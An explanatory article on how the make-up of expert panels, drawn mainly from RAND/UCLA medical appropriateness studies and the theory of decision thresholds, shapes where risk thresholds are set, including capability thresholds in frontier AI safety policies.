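# How the Composition of Expert Panels Affects Where AI Risk Thresholds Are Set

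## What expert panels decide and what an AI risk threshold is

An expert panel is a group of people chosen to give a joint judgment on a technical question. Medical societies convene panels to say which patients should have an operation, and governments convene them to say whether a chemical is safe to sell. Some companies and governments now ask experts when an AI model becomes dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The answer is often a threshold, a point fixed in advance beyond which somebody must assess the risk further, add safeguards or stop. A different group of people might choose a different point.

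Expert panels are most useful where evidence is lacking. In medicine, the strongest evidence comes from randomized controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. But many procedures have no suitable trial, and existing trials are often too coarse to cover the range of patients doctors must treat, as Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues explain in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (2001). Regulators of toxic chemicals face a similar problem. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) concluded that the basic difficulty in estimating health risks was sparse and uncertain knowledge, so analysts have to fill the gaps with inference and informed judgment. The gaps are even wider for AI. Aviation regulators can use data from past flights and knowledge of how aircraft fail. AI has little history of that kind and may fail in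 unprecedented ways, according to the *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

An expert panel may estimate a risk (how likely a harm is and how severe it would be), decide how much of that risk is acceptable, or judge whether a particular case, such as one patient or one AI model, exceeds an existing threshold. People often call all three "assessing the risk".

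The National Research Council committee, working under a directive from the US Congress, gave the classic account of the difference between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. It called the first risk assessment and the second risk management, in which officials weigh the assessment together with engineering, economic, social and political concerns. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) endorsed the distinction in 1984 and, according to EPA (2015), later relied on it in writing guidelines for risk assessment.

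The committee did not think the boundary was clear-cut. When an analyst has to infer a chemical's effects on people at low doses from tumors in animals at high doses, several mathematical models may fit the data but give different answers. The committee thought that choosing among them can involve policy as well as science. So a panel asked only for an estimate can still be influenced by its members' values, for instance if they err on the side of caution when choosing a model.

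In aviation, setting a risk limit is unusually separate from estimating the risk and comparing the two. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Once somebody has chosen that limit, engineers estimate the same probability for a given aircraft, and comparing the two numbers is close to arithmetic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this example and sets out the value judgments behind any such limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Better data on aircraft would inform those judgments but not settle them.

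### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

Much of the best evidence on panel membership comes from one method used in medicine. RAND, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed it in the 1980s to measure how often doctors performed procedures on patients who did not need them and failed to offer them to patients who did. It is based on the Delphi method, which RAND devised in the 1950s for military questions. In the Delphi method, experts answered questionnaires separately, saw the group's answers and then answered again. *An Adaptation of the RAND/UCLA Modified Delphi Panel Method* (Broder, Gibbs and Yermilov, 2022) explains that the aim was to stop the most senior or most insistent person from swaying the others.

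The medical version starts with a literature review that gives all members the same body of evidence, which is important for later comparisons between panels. Meanwhile, clinicians and researchers draw up a list of very specific patient scenarios. One scenario for heart surgery describes a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, reduced pumping capacity (an ejection fraction between 30 and 50 percent), a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have run from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery. The list comes with written definitions so that all members interpret terms such as "high surgical risk" the same way.

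The organizers then choose the panel. Panels traditionally have nine members, mainly because the first ones did, but Fitch and colleagues accept seven to fifteen. They suggest asking specialist societies for nominations and looking for leading clinicians without conflicts of interest, from different regions and kinds of practice, while avoiding people who are domineering or have rigid views on the subject. The organizers also decide the mix of specialties. A US panel on two heart procedures had three heart surgeons, three invasive cardiologists (who treat arteries through a catheter), one non-invasive cardiologist and two internists. A Spanish panel on the same procedures had four members from each of the three heart specialties and no internists, because internists in Spain do not take part in these decisions.

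Each member first rates every scenario alone, at home, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the procedure's expected harms greatly outweigh its expected benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean either that the two are about equal or that the member cannot tell. Members are supposed to picture an average patient with an average doctor in an average hospital, and to ignore cost.

They then meet for a day or two. Each member gets a sheet showing their own ratings beside the spread of everyone's, and a moderator leads a discussion of the scenarios on which they differ. Members sometimes find that they were imagining different patients, and they rewrite the scenario. When the disagreement is real, the moderator does not press for consensus. Each member then rates every scenario again, and these second ratings determine the classification.

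The median rating, which is the middle score when all the scores are in order, determines the verdict unless the panel disagrees. A median from 1 to 3 makes the procedure inappropriate for that scenario, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 7 to 9 makes it appropriate. If the panel disagrees, the scenario counts as uncertain whatever its median. A panel of eight to ten members disagrees when at least three members give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give a rating from 7 to 9. Panels of 11 to 13 need four members at each end, and panels of 14 to 16 need five. If the number of members is even, the median can fall on 3.5 or 6.5. Most researchers put such cases in the higher category, which Fitch and colleagues acknowledge is biased toward calling procedures appropriate.

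Suppose nine members give ratings of 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, but three ratings are at the low end and five at the high end, so the verdict is "uncertain". If one of the 3s had been a 4, the verdict would have been "appropriate".

A panel's result also depends on its aggregation rule, the way it turns individual judgments into one. In *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations*, Fons-Martinez, Ferrer-Albero and Diez-Domingo (2021) had 14 people, including patients, researchers, ethicists, a regulator and drug company staff, rate 53 recommendations about informed consent in clinical research. The study used a stricter rule than usual. A recommendation counted as appropriate only if the members positively agreed, with no more than four of the 14 outside the three-point band that contained the median. Eleven recommendations came out as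 uncertain, whereas all 53 would have been appropriate under the original rule. Anyone comparing two panels therefore has to check that both used the same aggregation rule.

The 1-to-9 score also mixes two of the three tasks. The method defines a procedure as appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing", so a panel member has to estimate the benefits and harms and also decide what margin is wide enough. A low score might reflect pessimism about the operation or a stricter standard for what makes an operation worthwhile, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. The third task, judging actual cases, comes later, when researchers compare patients' records with the panel's verdicts.

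### Kinds of AI threshold

The terms for AI thresholds are newer and less settled. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave 166 experts definitions of four main kinds of threshold.

| Kind of threshold | Stated in terms of | What crossing it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | The amount of computation used to train a model | The model gets closer scrutiny |
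| Capability threshold | What a model can do | The developer must add safeguards, or pause until it has them |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | The risk is too high to accept without further measures |
| Red line | A capability or behavior that is unacceptable in itself | No safeguards make the model acceptable |

Some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a capability together with the safeguards it requires, while others mean only the capability. "Red line" has no universally accepted definition either.

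Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk and its provider takes on extra duties. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can make a smaller model dangerous and a very large model may have only benign abilities. A risk threshold is much closer to what people care about. For AI, it might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. However, nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably.

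Capability thresholds are a compromise, and they have become the usual choice. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies and treats capability thresholds as a common component. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise describes identifying capability levels as a core part of such frameworks. But a capability is only a proxy for risk, because it leaves out who wants to misuse a model and how well defended the targets are. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues discuss this weakness in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

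Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator first choose a risk threshold, then map the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and finally look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Experts would have to supply many of the probabilities for these paths. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was.

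OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

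Somebody has to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones count as "hardened". In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met this threshold. It based the conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The threshold had not changed. The company's staff and advisers were judging whether Astra met it, and they treated doubt as a reason for safeguards. A different group might have asked for firmer proof before acting.

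### What would show that membership matters

The clearest test of whether membership affects a threshold would be to compare two panels that had different members but saw the same evidence, answered the same question and used the same aggregation rule. If they set different thresholds, membership would be the likely cause.

However, even panels chosen in the same way can be expected to differ somewhat by chance. Broder and colleagues report that independent panels agree about 90 percent of the time when they can rely on randomized trials, and 70 to 80 percent of the time when the evidence is weaker. They work for a consulting firm that runs such panels, so they have some stake in the method looking reliable. But Fitch and colleagues also cite a US study in which three randomly selected panels agreed less about hysterectomy than three similar panels did about heart procedures, for which the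 evidence was much stronger. A difference between a panel of surgeons and a mixed panel is therefore informative about the effect of membership only if it is larger than the differences between panels of the same kind. The pattern also suggests that membership can matter most where evidence is weak, as it is for most AI thresholds.

A correlation between who sat on a panel and what it decided is weak evidence that the membership caused the decision. If the Spanish heart panel had approved more operations than the US one, its lack of internists would be one possible reason. But the difference could also arise because organizers adapt the list of scenarios to each country, or because doctors in different countries may not mean the same thing by a "positive stress test". Similarly, an official who wants a lenient threshold may appoint lenient experts, but might have set a lenient threshold whatever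 they advised.

Proof that a panel's membership affects its judgments also would not show which panel was right. Panel members who perform a medical procedure generally rate it as more appropriate than other doctors do. This may be because they are defending their trade or because they know better than the others how well the procedure works.

The available research meets this standard to very different degrees. The closest match comes from medicine, where researchers have put the same procedures before panels with different members. Some experiments also vary who sits in a group. Studies of clinical guidelines compare the authors' financial interests with their recommendations, usually without holding the evidence fixed. When a government replaces a panel's members, researchers can compare decisions before and after, though the government's aims may have changed at the same time. The Intergovernmental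 Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a long record to study. For AI, most of the direct evidence comes from surveys, which can show that groups of experts hold different views but not what a panel drawn from them would decide.

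## Why membership can move a line when the evidence is the same

Two people can agree on how likely a harm is and still disagree about whether to act, because one worries more about missing a danger and the other about imposing needless restrictions. A panel whose members mostly share the first worry will tend to set a stricter threshold than one whose members mostly share the second, even if both panels have read the same reports.

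### When a risk is high enough to act on

Suppose a company has to decide whether to add safeguards to an AI model, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm in question. Let *p* be the probability of the harm without them. If the company adds safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, it bears a cost *C*. If it leaves them out and the harm occurs, the loss is *L*. Adding safeguards is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Leaving them out is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pL*. The company should therefore act when *pL* is at least (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

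*p* ≥ *C*/(*C* + *L*)

The probability at which an expert should act depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*. An expert who thinks the harm would be 99 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards should act at a probability of 1 percent. One who thinks it would be 9 times as bad should act at 10 percent. If both put the risk at 5 percent, the first wants safeguards and the second does not. New evidence would end their disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below 1 percent or to at least 10 percent.

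Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, applied this reasoning to medicine and derived two thresholds. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without further tests above the higher one. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values. They add a multiplier for how bad a patient considers the harm from treatment compared with the harm from the disease.

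The main example Djulbegovic and colleagues give is a patient who has had a blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding. Suppose the drug prevents 80 percent of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients. Someone who considers a bleed and a clot equally bad should take the drug if their risk of another clot without it is above 2.5 percent (2 divided by 0.8). For someone who considers a bleed three times as bad, the threshold is 7.5 percent. Many guidelines call a five-year recurrence risk above 30 percent high and one of 3 percent or less low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is not clear how these cutoffs were calculated.

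To set a capability threshold for AI, a panel member also has to judge the level of capability at which the probability of harm reaches *C*/(*C* + *L*). Members who disagree about the probabilities, the costs or both can therefore draw the line in different places.

Some evidence suggests that disagreements about existential risk from AI stem more often from beliefs about causes and forecasts than from values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and find where opposing arguments diverged. On this topic, about 40 percent of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26 percent were about forecasts and only 11 percent were about values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how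 gradually AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

Different values do not necessarily explain why experts want different AI thresholds. But nobody asked the podcast guests to choose a threshold, and two people who both consider extinction unacceptable may still disagree about how many years of delay they would accept to make it slightly less likely. Speakers also left more than 40 percent of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

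### Whether experts can leave their values out

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

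*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research, before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Its main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on this study when setting dioxin limits. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat livers at least three times: for the original study, for the EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumors each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

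A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will make it look more dangerous. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce the influence of a pathologist's worry about either mistake, but it could not work fully here because the livers of rats on the two higher doses were visibly damaged. Still, the three reviews do not show that the choice of pathologists, or who hired them, caused the different counts. The 1990 group also used a newer system for classifying liver abnormalities.

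The same study did not settle whether any dose of dioxin is safe. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumors than untreated rats, but there were only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1 percent increase. Some scientists nevertheless think a safe dose exists, because the tumors may be a by-product of liver damage that only higher doses cause. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

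The best-known reply to Rudner is to have scientists report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a scientist testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe therefore cannot suit both the vet and the doctor, but if the scientist gives them a probability, each can apply their own standard.

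For a panel, this would mean members estimate *p* and somebody else supplies *C* and *L*. The members' values would then have less influence on the threshold, though differences in their estimates would still affect it.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the weightiest against his view and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Douglas's rat liver example shows a more practical problem. Pathologists make many judgments about borderline cases before anybody calculates a probability, and the officials who receive the final number never see those judgments.

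Steele, in the later paper *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's reasoning but argues that science advisers still have to make value judgments for practical reasons. Hicks, Magnus and Wright, in *Reply to MacGillivray*, argue that inductive risk extends beyond statistical hypothesis tests to any inference whose premises could be true while its conclusion is false, which covers nearly all of science.

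Jeffrey's advice works best when experts can calculate a probability from plentiful data, as aviation engineers can. AI panels usually cannot, and they often have to give the kind of yes-or-no answer Rudner had in mind, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that evaluations used to set capability thresholds can contain implicit decisions about how much risk to tolerate.

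### What changing one member can do

The effect of a single appointment depends on how divided the panel is and how it combines its members' ratings. Suppose five members of a nine-member panel using the RAND/UCLA method rate an operation 8 and four rate it 5. The median is 8, so the operation is classed as appropriate. If one of the five were replaced by a doctor who rated it 5, the median would fall to 5 and the verdict would become "uncertain", although the other eight ratings were unchanged. The mean would fall only from 6.7 to 6.3.

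Replacing one member can change the panel's verdict because the panel is split almost evenly, with nobody between the two camps. If six members had rated the operation 8, changing the verdict would have taken two replacements, and if seven had, three.

Chance can produce the same effect even when no one chooses members for their views. Suppose 60 percent of a profession would rate the operation 8 and the rest would rate it 5. A randomly chosen panel of nine would have a median rating of 8 about 73 percent of the time, so two such panels would reach different verdicts about 39 percent of the time. If 70 percent of the profession would rate the operation 8, the median would be 8 about 90 percent of the time.

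NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separately chosen committees. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, reports that in both 2014 and 2021, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were not accepted by the other. Because the committees were of the same kind, this shows how much can depend on which reviewers happen to be chosen and how consistent each reviewer is. The figure is probably higher than it would be for most panels, because more selective processes tend to produce more arbitrary results.

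Membership matters more when the panel is choosing a number that can vary by orders of magnitude. In the British nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000, according to Koessler and colleagues. Suppose a panel has to choose a single limit, and five members would accept 1 in 10,000 while four would accept only 1 in 1,000,000. If one of the five is replaced by somebody who agrees with the four, the majority now favors a limit 100 times stricter.

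| Aggregation rule | Limit before the change | Limit after the change | Stricter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Geometric mean | About 1 in 77,000 | About 1 in 129,000 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary mean | About 1 in 18,000 | About 1 in 22,000 | 1.2 |

The geometric mean, which multiplies the nine numbers and takes the ninth root, is much steadier here, but it gives a limit that none of the members proposed. It is also vulnerable to extreme answers, since a single member who would accept no risk would bring it to zero, while the median might not move. The ordinary mean is more sensitive to high answers. If eight members chose 1 in 1,000,000 and one chose 1 in 10,000, that one member would make the limit 12 times as lenient as the others wanted. Membership matters under any rule, but the rule determines which members have the most influence.

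### Why a larger panel may not help

If one member can make such a difference, an obvious remedy is to appoint more of them. This works well only if the new members make different mistakes. Suppose each member's estimate has an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*. The error in the average of *n* members then has this variance:

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

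When the errors are independent, *r* is zero and the variance shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. When *r* is 0.5, the variance stays above half of *s*², however many people join. A panel of nine would then be worth only 1.8 independent members. Arbuzov calculates that twelve members with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, also found that the limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

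Experts' judgments resemble one another partly because they use the same information. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modeled mathematically why judges agree and found that correlations between the pieces of evidence were central. In the RAND/UCLA method, giving all members the same literature review makes panels easier to compare, but any flaw in the review can mislead everyone at once. It is hard to say how large *r* is in practice. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine, but those figures measure how similar the experts' judgments are, and experts may also agree because they are right.

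The formula assumes that errors are zero on average. If every member overestimates the benefit of an operation by one point, the panel's average will be one point too high whether it has nine members or nine hundred. Adding more people of the same kind makes the panel's answer more consistent but no less biased. Surgeons tend to rate their own procedures more highly than other doctors do, so a larger panel of surgeons would differ more reliably from a mixed panel, making the effect of membership easier to detect.

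### When diversity makes a panel more accurate

People from different backgrounds may make different mistakes, which would lower *r*. Even a less accurate outsider can then be worth including. Suppose one expert's typical error is 1, and that expert's estimate is averaged with a second person's. If their errors are independent, the average will be more accurate than the first expert alone as long as the second person's typical error is below about 1.7. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, that limit falls to about 1.05.

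Advocates of diverse groups often cite the diversity prediction theorem, which states that the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. More variety therefore makes the group's average more accurate if the members' average error stays the same, but not necessarily otherwise. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* gives an example with two groups of three people and a true value of zero. The first group's estimates are 12, −14 and 3, while the second group's are 0, −2 and 1. The first group is far more diverse, but both averages miss by one third because its members are also much less accurate. As *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out, the theorem is true by definition, so it cannot show that adding variety to a real group will help.

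There also has to be a right answer for the average to approach. The probability that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack has one, at least in principle, but how many times worse the attack would be than a year's delay in releasing the model can't be measured. Adding public health advocates to a panel of manufacturers may improve its estimates of a chemical's toxicity. It will also change how the panel weighs industry's costs against the public's health, and that change has nothing to do with accuracy. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. This can improve the panel's estimates, but doing well on those questions is no reason to prefer an expert's values.

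Who should supply those values is a question of legitimacy. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds for AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk and subverted democratic processes. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders. These positions concern who has the right to decide, so evidence that a different panel would predict harm more accurately would not refute them.

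A panel could ask its members for their probabilities and their values separately. Otherwise, even agreement can be misleading. Suppose one member puts the risk at 3 percent and would act at 1 percent, while another puts it at 12 percent and would act at 10 percent. Both vote for safeguards. If new evidence halves both estimates, the first will still want safeguards but the second will not.

### What happens when the members talk

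When members discuss their judgments instead of making them alone, they can correct misunderstandings and share things that only some of them know, but their errors can also become more alike. Giberson's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* describes an experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) in which people who learned what others had predicted gave more similar predictions afterward, but the average did not become more accurate. Closer agreement after a panel meets therefore does not necessarily mean that its ratings are more accurate.

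Members may also defer to whoever is most confident or senior. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions research on forecasting meetings in which one articulate, assertive participant swayed colleagues so much that the final forecast reflected that person's preferences. If a panel worked the same way, replacing that member could move the threshold more than replacing several others.

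Discussion can also push a group further in the direction its members already favored, which social psychologists call group polarization. If most panel members start out mildly in favor of an operation, they will probably hear more arguments for it than against it. Some may want to be seen as sharing the group's view, and move toward or beyond it. A small imbalance in who was appointed can then lead to a much firmer verdict. However, much of the classic research used students and mock jurors, so it is uncertain how strong the effect is among specialists who rate hundreds of detailed scenarios.

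The private second ratings in the RAND/UCLA method offer some protection, though members have already heard one another's views by then. Researchers can compare the ratings members made at home with those they made after the discussion to see how much of the panel's verdict came from members' initial views and how much from the meeting.

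## Different panels rating the same medical procedures

Medical researchers have tested the effect of panel membership in two main ways. Some divide an existing panel by specialty and compare the ratings of members who perform the procedure with the ratings of those who do not. These members have all read the same evidence and sat through the same discussion. Other researchers ask a second panel, often drawn from one specialty, to rate the same scenarios. This shows what a differently chosen panel would have decided, but the two panels' discussions may also differ for reasons unrelated to specialty.

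### Performers and other doctors on the same panel

In *Variations by Specialty in Physician Ratings* (1996), Kahan, Park and colleagues compared how 45 panel members rated the appropriateness of medical procedures. Members who performed a procedure themselves gave it the highest ratings on average, followed by specialists in related fields and then primary care doctors. The researchers then applied these ratings to procedures that patients had actually undergone. About one fifth were appropriate according to the performers' ratings but not according to the primary care doctors'.

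That figure compares the two ends of the range, so replacing one or two members of a mixed panel would usually change fewer verdicts.

Specialists can favor the procedures their own specialty performs, so differences between specialties don't simply reflect how keen each is on intervention. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001) had 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rate 842 scenarios. The scenarios covered bypass surgery, which surgeons perform, and angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens a blocked artery through a catheter. On the nine-point scale, the surgeons rated bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher than the cardiologists did, depending on the patient's condition, and rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower.

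Such differences can lead to conflicting advice. One panel's ratings of when to operate on abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery, differed markedly from the recommendations of vascular surgeons' professional societies. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compared the panel's three vascular surgeons with its six other doctors. On average, the surgeons rated surgery as more appropriate across 782 scenarios (5.1 versus 4.5) and more necessary across the 221 scenarios where the panel also rated necessity (6.8 versus 5.8). The surgeons also agreed more with the societies, and Herrin and colleagues concluded that the disagreement within the panel explained the conflict.

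The size of this gap is uncertain. An earlier conference abstract on the same panel (Herrin and Ballard, 1994) gave averages of 5.6 for the surgeons and 4.3 for the others, a gap more than twice as large. Both versions also depend on just three surgeons, however many scenarios they rated. One surgeon averaging 1.8 points above the other doctors could have produced the whole 0.6-point gap, even if the other two surgeons rated as those doctors did. The result is more convincing alongside the heart study and the work by Kahan and colleagues than alone.

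Members gave these final ratings after they had met, so the discussion had not removed the difference. But a gap of 0.6 points changes a verdict mainly where the panel's median is close to a boundary between categories.

### Panels from a single specialty

If people who perform a procedure rate it more highly, a panel made up only of them should approve it for more patients. Coulter (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, tested this with spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel had nine chiropractors, who use manipulation routinely, and the other had nine members drawn from both chiropractic and medicine. The chiropractors rated 1,570 scenarios, according to Shekelle, Adams and colleagues (1992), in *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain*. They were more likely than the mixed panel to rate a scenario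 as appropriate, but both panels rated more scenarios inappropriate than appropriate.

Leape and colleagues (1992) made a similar comparison for carotid endarterectomy, surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery and prevent strokes. Fitch and colleagues cite both this and the back pain study as evidence that single-specialty panels generally rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do.

The evidence on gallbladder removal is less consistent. *Effect of Panel Composition on Appropriateness Ratings* (Fraser and colleagues, 1994) compared an all-surgeon panel with a mixed one and found that the surgeons were more favorable to the operation, except for patients who also had other illnesses. Such illnesses can change ratings even when the panel stays the same. *The Effect of Comorbidity on Appropriateness Ratings for Two Gastrointestinal Procedures* (Kahn, Park and colleagues, 1991) had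 a nine-member panel rate 1,118 scenarios for gallbladder removal and endoscopy, first for otherwise healthy patients and then for sicker ones. When patients had other illnesses of medium severity, only 60 percent of the scenarios that the panel had called appropriate remained so. Surgeons may be especially aware of the dangers of operating on patients with other illnesses, which would explain why the surgeons in the 1994 study were not more favorable in those cases.

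A newer study of gallbladder removal found little difference between specialties. In *Development of explicit criteria for cholecystectomy*, Quintana, Cabriada and colleagues had six surgeons and six gastroenterologists rate 210 scenarios. The gastroenterologists tended to call fewer scenarios appropriate, but the two groups did not differ overall. The panel had no primary care doctors, who gave the lowest ratings in the work by Kahan and colleagues, and six people per specialty are too few to detect a small difference reliably.

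The most informative comparison concerns cataract surgery, because it involved three panels and real patients. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared ratings of 2,894 scenarios from a panel of ophthalmologists (eye doctors), a mixed panel that met in person and a mixed panel that worked by mail. It then matched the records of 1,020 operations to the scenarios.

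| Panel | Scenarios called inappropriate | Actual operations called appropriate | Actual operations called uncertain | Actual operations called inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists only | 0.4% | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Mixed, in person | 6.6% | 92% | 7% | 1.9% |
| Mixed, by mail | 7.3% | 70% | 26% | 3.5% |

The two mixed panels rated the scenarios similarly, and each ruled out roughly 200, while the ophthalmologists ruled out about 12. Yet the ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met in person approved the same share of actual operations. The 1,020 patients fell into only 259 of the 2,894 scenarios, and most had the operation for reasons that both panels accepted. A panel's membership can therefore affect its ratings of many scenarios but few actual operations, if the disputed scenarios are rare among patients.

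The mail panel's ratings of actual operations differed from those of both other panels, mainly because it rated so many operations uncertain. Both its different membership and the way it worked may have contributed. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, followed a Dutch heart panel through 1,126 scenarios and found that many verdicts changed from uncertain to definite between the first and second rounds. Fewer verdicts may change this way when a panel works by mail.

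### How far similar panels disagree

The baseline for judging these differences comes mainly from the US comparison of randomly selected panels that Fitch and colleagues cite. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) describes it in full. Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers randomly drew nine-member mixed panels from the nominees, keeping the balance of specialties the same. Three panels on restoring blood flow to the heart worked independently on identical scenarios, as did three on hysterectomy, the removal of the uterus.

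When deciding whether a heart procedure was inappropriate, pairs of panels agreed on 94 to 96 percent of scenarios. For hysterectomy, they agreed on 70 to 88 percent. These figures look reassuring, especially for the heart, but panels that rarely call anything inappropriate will agree on most scenarios even if they choose the inappropriate ones at random. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

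kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two panels each call 5 percent of scenarios inappropriate, they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 95 percent gives a kappa of only 0.47. In that case, only half of the scenarios that one panel calls inappropriate would also be inappropriate according to the other.

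Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues found that panels agreed much better on which heart procedures were necessary (kappa 0.83) than on which were inappropriate (0.52). For inappropriate hysterectomies, the kappa was 0.51. When they applied each panel's verdicts to real patients, the proportion of inappropriate procedures varied by 100 percent, or a factor of about two, depending on the panel, while the proportion of necessary ones varied by only 20 percent. They concluded that the ratings alone should not direct an individual patient's care.

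Some of this disagreement arises because people do not always give the same answer twice. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, reviewed 37 studies of the method. When researchers repeated ratings for joint replacement, bypass surgery and carotid surgery, kappa was between 0.64 and 0.81. Kappa between different panels ranged from 0.52 to 0.83.

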